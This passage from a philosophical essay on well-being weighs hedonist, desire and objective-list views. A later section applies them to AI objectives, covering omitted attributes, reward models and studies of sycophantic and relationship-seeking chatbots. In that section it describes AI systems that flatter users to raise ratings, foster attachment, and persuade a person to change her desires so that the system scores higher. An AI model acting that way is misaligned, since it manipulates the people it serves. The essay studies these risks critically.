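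Suppose Haydn gets an average of 50 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, a total of 3,850. If the oyster gets a tenth of a unit a year, its total passes Haydn's after 38,500 years. Different figures would change only how long this takes. A hedonist who multiplies intensity by duration therefore has to recommend the oyster's life if it is long enough.

This hedonist can also miss the difference between Anna's two lives, because the deep Anna's joys and sorrows can cancel out, as they can in Kahneman's totals of experienced utility. If they do, and the efficient Anna is mildly content every day, the hedonist will rank the efficient life higher.

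Crisp's reply borrows Mill's competent judge. A woman has drunk ice-cold lemonade on a hot day and has just read *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. She may say that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel, because she enjoyed its wit, syntax and characterization. Crisp holds that enjoyment is still the only thing that benefits her, and that what she enjoys explains why one enjoyment is so much better than the other.

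But this works only if the hedonist stops adding up enjoyments, because otherwise enough glasses of lemonade will provide more enjoyment than any novel. She then has to explain why more lemonade can't make up for the absence of the novel's wit, without saying that wit is good for the reader apart from the enjoyment it gives.

Crisp also considers an angel who alters the soul's desires so that, as an oyster, it will want its warm-bath feeling very strongly. In this paper he takes a pleasure to be an experience that someone wants for how it feels, and the stronger the desire, the greater the enjoyment. He accepts that the oyster life would then be better for the soul. He suggests that we resist this because we strongly prefer Haydn's life and value things like creativity for their own sake. A hedonist who defines pleasure by desire therefore shares the preference theorist's problem. If the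 efficient Anna wanted her faint feelings strongly enough, they would count as great pleasures.

### Counting only new pleasures

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, keeps hedonism but denies that lifetime well-being is simply the sum of a life's pleasures. He holds that a pleasure makes someone's life as a whole go better only if it brings something qualitatively new into that life. On this view, an oyster whose pleasure never varies gains nothing from living another million years after its first afternoon.

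Bramble is mainly concerned with Fred Feldman's example of Porky, a man who spends his life enjoying obscene activities in a pigsty and is never ill, lonely or bored. Heathwood objected that Porky could find variety by switching farms and animals. Bramble answers that these changes would mostly give Porky the same pleasure in new ways, because he isn't getting to know anyone or learning anything.

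He also thinks people underrate the pleasures of love, learning and art. Bodily pleasures come on suddenly, in a particular part of the body, so they are hard to miss. The others build up slowly and hold our attention on something else, so we may notice only a small part of them. He quotes Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator with a bad bearing, whose whine can spoil someone's day without her noticing it until it stops. People can presumably overlook pleasant experiences in the same way.

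Many readers will think that a cup of coffee adds something to a person's life even if it tastes exactly as it did yesterday. Bramble replies that apparent repetitions often contain something new, such as different company, and that exact repetitions can still help by relaxing or reviving us. But someone's last cup of coffee before she dies still seems good for her, even though she has nothing left to be revived for. If Bramble's principle that exactly repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves also applied to pain, the hundredth identical migraine would do no harm in itself. If it doesn't apply to pain, he needs to explain why pleasure and pain differ.

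Bramble's theory handles the case of the man who plays the same Bach prelude for forty years better than a desire theory does. Bramble says that enjoyment of a piece of music can deepen over time, so the man's evenings of playing at seventy may contain new pleasures even if he wants those evenings no more than he did at thirty. On this theory, Anna also benefits from the kinds of joy that her deep life contains and her efficient life lacks, even if she doesn't want them. Bramble could add that she is a poor judge of what she is missing. But he counts depth as a benefit only when it is pleasant, so her grief still counts against the deep life.

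### Interesting experiences

Besser (2023), in *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, argues that pleasure isn't the only feeling that is good for people in itself. In her sense, an experience is interesting when it captures someone's attention, makes her curious and gets her thinking. Two women read the same biography of Jack Kerouac. One is enthralled and plans to read all ten current biographies of him. The other forces herself to finish and remembers only that he abandoned his daughter. Both read the same book, so the value must lie in how the first reader experiences it.

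An interesting experience needn't be pleasant. Besser mentions reading about the young women who followed Charles Manson, and coming across a snake on a path, where the discomfort is part of the interest. It needn't be important either. If Rawls's grass-counter finds the grass interesting, counting it is to that extent a good way to spend time.

A desire theorist can say that interesting experiences are good for people because people want them while having them. Besser and Oishi (2020), in *The psychologically rich life*, reply that people often have no desire for an interesting experience beforehand, since surprise is part of what makes it interesting. They accept that people want the experience once it is happening, but say people want it because it is already valuable, which is the earlier charge of wrong explanation applied to curiosity.

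Besser's theory doesn't clearly favour the deep life. The efficient Anna could be completely absorbed in designing a hull without feeling joy or dread. Besser does think the most robust kinds of engagement produce feelings as well as thoughts, which gives the deep Anna some advantage. But strong feelings don't always engage the mind, as Besser's critics point out.

In *Reimagining the Quality of Life*, Besser (2023) applied the theory to people with severe cognitive impairments, and two philosophers responded. Barbara Montero pointed to people with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose thoughts occupy them constantly and do them no good. Neera Badhwar observed that a terrified person is neither bored nor having an interesting experience. In *Do All Interesting Experiences Add to the Quality of Life?*, she also rejects the claim that a patient can benefit from an interesting experience that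 doesn't resonate positively with the patient at all.

Besser (2023), in *Engagement, Experience, and Value*, answers that engagement requires a mind that is willing as well as active, where "willing" means something like embracing what is going on. On this account, obsessive thoughts keep the mind active without engaging it, because they are intrusive and unwanted, and real terror leaves the mind unable to engage. By this standard, Anna's winter of dread may add nothing to the deep life, since dread also tends to bring repeated, unwelcome thoughts.

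The answer also brings Besser closer to the preference theorist. If obsessive thoughts fail to benefit people because they are unwanted, perhaps interesting ones succeed because people want them. Besser can say that obsessive thoughts fail because the person can't do anything with them, and that being unwanted is only a sign of this. To separate the two explanations, we would need someone fully engaged by something she doesn't want to be engaged by. A reader who can't put down a book about a murderer, and wishes she had never opened it, comes close, but she also seems to want to read on.

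Montero also doubts that all interesting experiences share one feeling, and suggests that their value may come from our positive attitudes towards them. Besser insists that they do share a feeling. If she gave up that claim, her theory would be hard to tell apart from a desire theory.

Besser's view is lenient toward people who don't care for richness. She accepts Railton's requirement that a good must engage people, but interprets this as engaging most people, to varying degrees. The philosopher Jyl Gentzler states the requirement more strictly, so that a good must resonate with the very person it is good for. Besser avoids a direct conflict with this version by holding that everyone responds to the interesting at least a little, and she leaves each person to decide how much weight to give it. So Besser could tell the efficient Anna that interesting experiences are good for her when she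 has them, but that she may reasonably build her life around something else.

### Films that hurt

People generally try to avoid pain, yet they buy tickets to films they expect to make them miserable. The usual explanation is that the acting and the story give them enough pleasure to make up for the pain. Smuts, in *Painful Art and the Limits of Well-Being*, thinks this misdescribes the experience. His favourite example is an episode of Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*. Marianne is delighted when her husband turns up early at their summer house, until he tells her he has fallen in love with another woman and is leaving that night. The conversation lasts about half an hour. Smuts says that if someone stopped the film and asked him about it, he would answer through tears that it was terrific and absolutely crushing.

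Smuts concludes that audiences want painful experiences partly for their own sake, and cites the way they praise a film for devastating them. He argues that the desire for insight doesn't fully explain why viewers put up with the pain, because the insights are usually banal. We already know that people can be cruel.

The viewers want to feel devastated and they do, so they pose no problem for a general preference account. They pose more of a problem for Heathwood's theory of pleasure. If Smuts is right that viewers want their anguish for its own sake, that theory counts the anguish as a pleasure. Heathwood could answer, as he does about pins and needles, that they want something else for its own sake, such as to be deeply moved.

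Smuts, by contrast, favours a narrow theory of well-being, on which painful art is sometimes bad for the people who seek it out, but he thinks it can still make their lives more worth living. Someone who accepts this could reject premise 3 of the objection by saying that Anna's deep life is more worth living than the efficient one but not better *for her*. This reply depends on distinguishing worth from well-being. If the worth of a life is something Anna has reason to want for her own sake, it is hard to see why it isn't part of what is good for her.

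Smuts's evidence also comes from people who choose their pain and can leave the cinema. Anna didn't choose her friend's death, and if she doesn't want to feel her grief, we can learn little from film audiences about whether feeling it benefits her.

### Putting depth on the list

An objective list theorist can add deep feeling to the things that are good for people, though it isn't one of the usual items. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. The efficient life does well on achievement, while the deep life may do better on friendship if a friendship is a greater good when the friends feel more for each other.

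In *The Value of Consciousness*, Kriegel argues that experience matters apart from its pleasantness. Suppose you must either lose all consciousness tonight, while your body goes on behaving as before, or stay conscious with considerably more frustration and pain than pleasure. Kriegel expects most people to choose to stay conscious unless the pain is overwhelming, and infers that we value being conscious as such. This seems right about most people. But the efficient Anna is conscious too, so the argument doesn't show that she would gain from feeling more. Someone could also think that any conscious life is worth having and that its depth makes no further difference.

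If depth is good in itself, a list theorist can tell Anna that she is overlooking it. Shepherd, in *Consciousness and Moral Status*, distinguishes the value people place on things from the value experiences have. When a friend sees nothing in a great film, we tend to think the value is there and the friend has missed it. But the friend has seen the film, so people can argue with him about particular scenes. The value of feelings Anna hasn't had is harder to point out to her.

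Hybrid theories combine a list of goods with a requirement about what the person wants or enjoys. Parfit's compromise requires both a good thing and a strong desire for it, so on this view depth does not benefit Anna. According to van der Deijl, new experiences, human compassion, a sense of self-understanding and the like may all contribute to well-being as long as the person enjoys them. Anna's elation would therefore count toward her well-being more readily than her grief. A disjunctive theory would be more generous, since something could benefit a person either by being on the list or by being what she wants. Van Weelden (2017) argues in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value* that existing theories either leave out things that are good for us or sometimes can't explain why those things are good.

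Suppose a hybrid theorist keeps Anna's scores for satisfied desires and adds *d* points for depth, of which *e* points are for deep feelings that she enjoys. Leaving aside any deduction for suffering, the results are as follows:

| When depth counts | Election won (deep, efficient) | Election lost (deep, efficient) | Deep life ahead after losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not she wants it | 16 + *d*, 16 | 10 + *d*, 16 | *d* > 6 |
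| Only if she enjoys it | 16 + *e*, 16 | 10 + *e*, 16 | *e* > 6 |
| Only if she wants it | 16, 16 | 10, 16 | Never |

The theorist can't infer *d* from Anna's choices, as we could infer the strength of a desire for depth, because she would give up nothing for depth. Anyone who says that *d* is greater than 6 has to support the claim with something other than her choices.

### Measuring a psychologically rich life

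Psychologists have begun to study richness separately from happiness and meaning. Besser and the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi define a psychologically rich life as one full of experiences that engage and arouse the mind. For most people, such a life involves variety, complexity and a range of deep emotions, experienced first-hand or through novels, films and sport. Besser and Oishi associate a happy life with comfort and security, and a meaningful one with purpose, virtue and contribution to something of value.

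An experience can be novel without being rich. One student saw a man studying shirtless in a shared lounge and wondered why, but the puzzle didn't stir a range of emotions or change how she saw anything. Another went to her first professional wrestling match expecting fake violence. She laughed, cheered, felt outraged, learned that the wrestlers did charity work and came home with a different view of them. Besser and Oishi count only the second experience as rich. Rich experiences don't require money, since they also credit them to the concierge in Muriel Barbery's novel *The Elegance of the Hedgehog*, who rarely goes out but reads *Anna Karenina*.

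In a test of whether richness is a separate dimension, 583 college students rated how well each of 15 words, such as "comfortable", "purposeful" and "interesting", described their lives. A statistical model with three underlying factors (happiness, meaning and richness) fitted the answers well, and better than models that merged any of the factors. Besser and Oishi conclude that some of the students led happy lives, others meaningful ones and others rich ones. That conclusion goes too far, because the analysis groups words, not people. It shows that students who call their lives interesting don't always call them comfortable, but a student could score high on all three factors.

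Research assistants also rated the lives described in more than 100 *New York Times* obituaries from June 2016. Lives rated as richer tended to be rated as less happy (a correlation of −0.26) and more meaningful (0.37). These ratings are impressions of unusually prominent people, based on short articles, and obituary writers may well leave out quiet contentment. But the results fit the idea that a life can be rich without being pleasant.

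In another study, 203 students kept a diary for 14 days. They reported more life satisfaction on days when they had more free time, but more richness on days when they had less. Taking a short trip was the best predictor of richness, while partying was the best predictor of both satisfaction and meaning.

Besser and Oishi also followed 43 American students through a semester abroad and compared them with 100 who stayed on campus. The groups reported about equally rich lives at the start. By the end, the students abroad reported richer lives, while their life satisfaction and sense of meaning hadn't changed. The students weren't assigned to the groups at random, so those who went may have been more open to new experiences. Still, the equal starting point makes it more likely that the travel made a difference. An earlier comparison between 97 Chinese students in the United States and 169 in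 China didn't establish that the groups started out equal. The students abroad again reported richer lives, but also more satisfying ones.

These measures don't exactly track the difference between Anna's two lives. The efficient Anna runs a boatyard and fights an election, and she might truthfully call her life eventful and interesting. A questionnaire would distinguish her from the deep Anna only to the extent that it measured the depth and range of her emotions.

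### Which life people would choose

Besser and Oishi say that people choose and value psychologically rich lives, and treat this as important evidence that such lives are good. In a survey that Oishi and colleagues published in 2020, people in nine countries said whether their ideal life would be happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. Roughly 7 to 17 per cent chose the psychologically rich life, depending on the country. The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and how their lives would have differed if they could undo it. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

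Respondents could pick only one life, and someone who puts happiness first may still want richness a great deal, so the first result doesn't mean that more than four fifths of people are like Anna. In the tie version of her case, even a very weak desire for depth puts the deep life ahead, and a question about people's first choice can't detect a weak desire. Similarly, the question about regrets shows which improvement stands out to people, but not how much they would give up for it.

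The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and their colleagues developed a method better suited to measuring the strength of preferences. In a study published in 2014, they asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of well-being. One choice might be between slightly better health and slightly more freedom. From these choices, they estimated the relative weight people gave to a small improvement in each aspect. Aspects related to family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction all had high weights.

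This is close to how we measured the strength of Anna's desire for depth, by what she would give up to satisfy it. But the estimates are averages, which can hide a minority who care intensely about richness and another group who don't care at all. The choices are also hypothetical, and a respondent who has never felt deeply may not know what she is turning down.

In a 2012 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater subjective well-being. The answers usually matched. But a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status helped explain people's choices even after the researchers controlled for expected well-being. So people don't always want what they think will make them feel best, and someone could want a deeper life that she expects to be less happy.

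For a preference theorist, results like these show how often richness can count as a benefit. Each answer bears only on the life of the person who gives it, so if 17 per cent of a country would put a rich life first, that is no reason to think that richness benefits the others.

Besser thinks that wanting something is some evidence that it is good, but doesn't make it good. Yet if some people's choice of a rich life is evidence that such a life is good, the choice of a happy life by a larger number must be evidence too, perhaps that happiness matters more.

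Suppose a student spends a semester abroad only because her parents insist. She is no more satisfied afterwards than before. On a questionnaire, she reports that her life is richer, but says truthfully that she never wanted the richness and still doesn't care about it. A preference theorist and Besser can both accept all her answers and still disagree about whether the semester benefited her. If it satisfied none of her other desires, the preference theorist says it did her no good in itself, whereas Besser says it was good for her in itself if she found it interesting.

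## What an agent should optimise

The student's parents had to decide what counted as good for her before they could decide what to insist on. A maximiser has to make the same decision. A maximiser is any agent, such as a parent, a company or a computer program, that scores its options on some measure and takes whichever scores highest. Its choices therefore depend on what the measure includes.

Suppose someone planning Anna's week has ten free hours to divide between her goals, such as the boatyard, and depth, meaning time to listen to music, sit with a grieving neighbour or let a feeling run its course. If the planner's measure counts only hours spent on goals, the best plan scores 10 and includes no depth. This is true even if the planner has nothing against depth, because each hour of it takes an hour from her goals and lowers the score by one point.

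Now suppose the measure also adds 4√*d* points for *d* hours of depth, so the total is (10 − *d*) + 4√*d*. Each hour of depth takes one point away from goals. The first hour adds 4 points, the fourth adds about 1.07, and the fifth adds about 0.94, which is less than the point lost. The best plan is therefore six hours on goals and four on depth, for a score of 6 + 8 = 14.

The best plan can leave out depth even when the measure includes it. If each hour of depth were worth a flat 0.9 points, the best plan would still spend all ten hours on goals. With the square root, the best plan includes some depth even at a small weight, because the first few minutes are worth so much. If we replace the 4 with a 1, depth still gets a quarter of an hour.

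If Anna wants depth and the planner leaves it out, preference theorists and their critics can agree that the ten-hour plan is bad for her. If she doesn't want depth, they disagree, because preference theorists think the planner was right to leave it out. Most research on AI objectives is about objectives that omit or misrepresent what people want, so preference theorists can accept nearly all of it.

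### Omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the ten-hour result. In their model, a person is better off with more of any of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so having more of one attribute eventually requires having less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. The person gives a robot an objective that rises with some of these attributes but omits at least one, and the robot improves its score as far as it can.

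Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a higher score, so the world wouldn't have settled. In Anna's case, the minimum for depth is zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this needn't be a bad outcome, and it wouldn't be if an hour of depth really were worth only 0.9 points to her.

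Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which the outcome must be bad. Roughly, if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any level, however low. This doesn't apply to Anna's ten hours, because time spent on depth can't fall below zero, and the most she can lose from the omission is the difference between 14 and 10. It might apply to how well she gets on with her family, which can keep getting worse after it has stopped being good.

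Designers often omit things because they are hard to measure. In the paper's main example, a company that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the program's objective. As the program optimises these two, overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. Depth of feeling is surely as hard to measure as community well-being, so designers may well leave it out even if they and their users value it.

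One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything that its objective omits. Suppose Anna now spends five hours on goals and two on depth, and wastes three. A robot that can't change her depth hours can still turn the wasted hours into goal hours, which raises her total from about 10.7 to 13.7. That is slightly worse than the best plan, but much better than the 10 she would get if the robot also turned her two depth hours into goal hours.

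Another remedy is to let the person revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that would then benefit her most for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this makes her steadily better off if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. But they assume that she can tell which attributes matter most and that what matters to her stays the same. If Anna's feelings fade a little each year, she may never think of adding depth to the objective.

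### Competition

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that an agent whose objective includes depth may still be outcompeted by agents that don't care about it. Much of what people value, such as humour, love, art and play, takes time and energy. If future agents can copy and modify themselves, those that devote all their resources to surviving and multiplying may come to outnumber those that also enjoy their lives, even if nobody wants this. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules, until perhaps nothing conscious is left.

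Suppose two groups start with equal resources, which grow each year by 1 per cent for every weekly hour spent on goals. The first group spends six hours on goals and four on depth, so its resources grow by 6 per cent a year. The second spends all ten hours on goals, so its resources grow by 10 per cent. After fifty years, the first group holds about 14 per cent of their combined resources, and after a hundred years about 2 per cent.

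The argument assumes that depth is a competitive handicap, which it may not be. Someone who dreads failure may prepare more carefully, and people may prefer to work with someone who would grieve for them. Bostrom replies that these capacities were useful in past conditions but are not guaranteed to remain useful. He thought that preventing the outcome would require a single authority, or something that works like one, to set limits for everyone. If he is right, choosing a good objective for one agent achieves little, because agents with narrower objectives may replace it.

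### How AI systems learn from comparisons

Chatbot developers usually derive an objective from raters' judgments rather than writing one by hand. The chatbot produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one according to criteria such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The rater may be a person or another language model. After many comparisons, the developers train a separate program, called a reward model, to score responses in a way that fits the raters' choices. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

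The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater chooses A is

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)),

where exp(*a*) is the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A is ahead by 1 the probability is about 0.73, and if A is ahead by 2 it is about 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, just as the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary.

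The formula is the two-option case of a model that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls Boltzmann rationality. In that model, people usually choose the option with the higher utility, and they do so more often as the difference in utility grows. Some newer training methods use the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

When developers pool the choices of many raters, the gap between two responses' scores shows how reliably raters prefer one, which can differ from how much they care. Suppose 100 people compare two letters of condolence. Half choose the first because it moves them to tears, and half choose the second because they find the first slightly overwritten, so the letters get equal scores. If 95 of the 100 prefer one of two other letters because it has a nicer greeting, the formula gives that letter a lead of about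 2.9, even though the difference is trivial.

The scores also don't record why anyone chose as they did. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example, in *Full-Stack Alignment*, of someone who puts her career before her relationships. Her choice looks the same whether it comes from her own ambition or other people's pressure. We could add her reasons to the description of each option, but Edelman and colleagues think this would require too many options to be practical.

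The scores also don't measure how things turn out. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot whether to go canvassing on the morning after her friend's funeral. One response encourages her to go and another suggests that she take the week off. A rater who has never met Anna reads both and picks one. How Anna feels that week can't affect the comparison, because it has already been made. A developer could ask her afterwards, but in most comparisons raters judge only the texts, not how people's lives go after reading them.

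*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 about aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. These percentages probably overstate how common the approach is, because the reviewers drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known papers on training models with human feedback. The reviewers also report that 66 per cent of the papers described values in a "thin" way, without social context, but their annotators agreed on this only about half the time.

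### The preferentist approach

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" for a group of views about AI and human choice. These views hold that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and that rational agents maximise expected utility. They also hold that an AI system should satisfy a person's preferences as far as possible if it serves only her, and people's preferences in aggregate if it serves many. Someone could accept all this without holding a preference-satisfaction account of well-being. She might think, for example, that pleasure is what makes lives go well but that a machine should not decide how much of it people have.

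In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could aim at: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would ideally have, her interests and her values. Following instructions literally can go badly wrong, as when a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following intentions avoids that mistake, but Gabriel asks whether he would want an agent to do what he intends or what is good for him. If the efficient Anna's planner gives her ten hours of goals, it does what she intends, but the objector would deny that this is good for her.

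Gabriel adds that we can't settle such questions by collecting more data about how people behave, because people can be mistaken about what they ought to do or want. The data may not even settle what they do want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. To infer Anna's preferences from her behaviour, a system needs a prior assumption about how the two are related.

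### Adding experience to the outcomes

The smallest change to current practice is to keep using preferences but describe the options more fully. The planner could ask Anna to choose between a contented hour at the boatyard and an hour of grief shared with a friend, rather than between an hour at the boatyard and an hour off. If she cares about how her life feels, she could then say so, and the planner would assign a weight to depth of experience.

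The main difficulty is the number of descriptions. Just twenty yes-or-no features produce over a million possible outcomes and about 550 billion pairs to compare. Edelman and colleagues point out that whoever chooses the questions therefore needs some idea of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, we have to know to ask about keeping promises under pressure. Likewise, a developer who has never thought about depth won't ask about it.

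The objective may also have the wrong form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many systems use a reward that depends only on the current state of the world, which can't represent preferences about how events fit together over time. Anna might want the elation of the launch to come after years of work on the hull, and might not care for the same elation produced by a pill. A reward that depends only on how she feels at the moment would be the same in both cases.

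Another suggestion is to replace the single score with several. The deep life might then score 10 for achievement and 9 for depth, and the efficient life 16 and 2. This preserves the difference between the lives and allows that neither may be better. But the planner still has to divide the ten hours, and the two scores don't determine how.

If Anna has no preference about depth, more detailed questions won't produce one, and her planner will still give it no time.

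### Recording reasons

Edelman and colleagues want to change what the system represents. They describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommendation program, then "daily active users" at the company that runs it, and then quarterly revenue for investors. At each stage, decision-makers see less of what the person cared about. They propose "thick models of value", a family of methods that would distinguish values such as love and responsibility from cravings and fads, and would represent how a person's values support one another. If a user asks for help with her health, an assistant might work out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

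Some developers instead give a chatbot its values as a plain-text list of principles. Edelman and colleagues object that such texts leave the language model to interpret the words, so a slogan can have as much influence as a considered value.

A thick model could record that someone wants depth *because* she thinks grief honours the dead. This partly answers the objection that preference theories give the wrong explanation, since the model would represent her own explanation as well as how much she would give up for it. The model could also distinguish two versions of Anna who both go canvassing after the funeral, one because she believes in the campaign and one because she can't face an empty house.

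But somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues propose to include what most people would recognise as legitimate values. They compare their approach to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. Yet they criticise theories of informed preference for quietly relying on outside judgements about what is good for people. Classifying someone's evenings of scrolling as a craving is also such a judgement. They admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

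### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same doubts about preferences. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. The standards might require a program that books Anna's appointments to mention that she has put canvassing on the morning after a funeral, and then to book it if she confirms. They might require a program that offers bereavement counselling to ask how she is. Neither program would need to calculate how good Anna's life is.

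Having an agent follow negotiated standards avoids much of the trouble with utility numbers, and it resembles how we treat human professionals. We expect a good accountant to warn a client about a reckless purchase, not to maximise her well-being. But the negotiators still have to decide what is worth a warning. If they think flatness harms people, they may want the counselling program to raise it with Anna, but if they think it harms only people who mind it, they will want the program to leave her alone. They may also find it easiest to agree on things they can all check, such as accuracy and politeness, in which case the standards would again omit depth.

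Role norms can also be paternalistic. Suppose the planner's rules require four hours of depth a week, whatever the client says. The rule raises Anna's total from 10 to 14 if depth is good for her as the formula with 4√*d* implies, but lowers it to 6 if depth is worth nothing to her. A planner who is unsure could give the weight of 4 a probability *p* and maximise the expected total, which means spending 4*p*² hours on depth. That is one hour if *p* is one half and fifteen minutes if *p* is a quarter.

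Anna could fairly complain that the fifteen minutes are her time, even if they seem a modest compromise. The same reasoning would justify setting aside a few minutes each for knowledge, beauty and anything else on a philosopher's list of goods. The planner could partly meet this complaint by suggesting the fifteen minutes and letting her decline.

### Rewarding reported feelings

If the scores leave out experience, a developer might ask people how they feel and train the system to raise their ratings. Feelings would then count whether or not anyone had expressed a preference about them. But a single rating of how good someone feels would miss depth for the same reason that Kahneman's sum of pleasant and unpleasant moments does. The system would learn to promote depth only if the developer asked people about it.

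A system that learns from such answers can also raise them without improving anything else. It might ask when people are most cheerful, or flatter them just before asking. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested what flattery does over time. They had American adults discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. Participants were given a "sycophantic" version that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral version, or one that challenged them. The study included 1,364 people, counting a control group that had no chatbot.

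People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations than those who used the neutral one. A developer who rewarded these ratings would therefore train chatbots to affirm people. But the sycophantic group also became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with others. The statistical analysis suggests that the chatbot came close to making them feel as understood as their friends did, and that this made the friends seem worse by comparison. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the three chatbots didn't differ in how they affected participants' general emotional well-being.

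People's reports can also depend on things other than what the system did. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), some people chose whether to talk to an AI or a human and then got either the partner they had chosen or the other one. The AI's advantage in short empathic conversations came mainly from people who had preferred it beforehand. A language model rated the AI's responses to people who had chosen it as no more empathic than its responses to people who hadn't, so the two groups apparently experienced much the same treatment differently. Someone who thinks experience is what matters can accept that the people who chose the AI benefited more, but a developer couldn't tell from people's reports that the choice made the difference rather than the response.

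### Leaving it to the person

A developer who wants to avoid both paternalism and manipulated ratings can offer several kinds of system and let people choose. This treats Anna as the authority on her own life. It also works well if people choose what they later find good.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave another 500 people short conversations with all three versions of the chatbot, without saying which was which, and asked which one they would most want to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The experiment shows that offering a choice wouldn't have steered most people away from the sycophantic version. It doesn't show that anyone chose a version that later made them less satisfied, because these people weren't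 in the three-week trial.

In a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of one chatbot. The researchers had altered its internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for instance by joking, disclosing things about itself and showing an interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers tracked them over time to see whether liking, the pleasure people take in something, would diverge from wanting, the drive to keep seeking it.

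In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen somewhat and ratings of the others had risen. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship. People's sense of being understood declined. After four weeks, there was no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

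So liking fell while signs of wanting rose. The evidence about wanting comes mostly from what people said about their feelings and intentions, because the researchers set how often they talked and which version they had. Sadness also grew mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that it was ending. The fall in liking is better established because it rests on more than 37,000 ratings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people's short-term preferences, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much they will like relationship-seeking behaviour later.

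The results matter for the choice between behavioural and felt desires. Suppose someone opens a companion app more and more often while it appeals to her less and less. Each conversation benefits her more than the last if the strength of her desire depends on her choices, but less if it depends on how much the app appeals to her. A developer who counts how often people return would be measuring the kind of desire that Heathwood thinks has no bearing on well-being. But people's sadness at parting suggests that something about the chatbot still attracted them, so on his theory the benefit wouldn't simply fall with the engagement ratings.

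### Changing what people want

In the companion trial, the system produced some of people's desire for it. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, worries that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants that they have helped to create, strengthen or narrow. Getting what they want would then be weak evidence of how well people are doing. This argument is about what could happen and includes no data, but the ten-hour example shows how a maximiser might come to shape the wants it satisfies without anyone intending it.

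Suppose Anna does want depth, so her week is worth (10 − *d*) + 4√*d* to her. The best plan then scores 14. Her planner can also spend one of the ten hours persuading her to care twice as much about her goals, which makes each goal hour worth 2 points to her. The best plan for the remaining nine hours is eight on goals and one on depth, which scores 16 + 4 = 20 by her new desires but only 8 + 4 = 12 by her old ones. A planner that maximises the satisfaction of whatever Anna ends up wanting will therefore persuade her, and her time for depth will fall from four hours to one.

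The planner hasn't disobeyed Anna or left depth out of its objective. She may also be sincerely pleased with the result, and if someone asks her afterwards whether she minds having changed, she may say no.

We could stop this by scoring every plan by the desires Anna had at the start. The planner would then have no reason to persuade her, because the hour of persuasion would only lower her score by a point. But this is the reactive account of new desires, and it has the same difficulty with education. Under that rule, a tutoring program would get no credit for a child's new love of novels.

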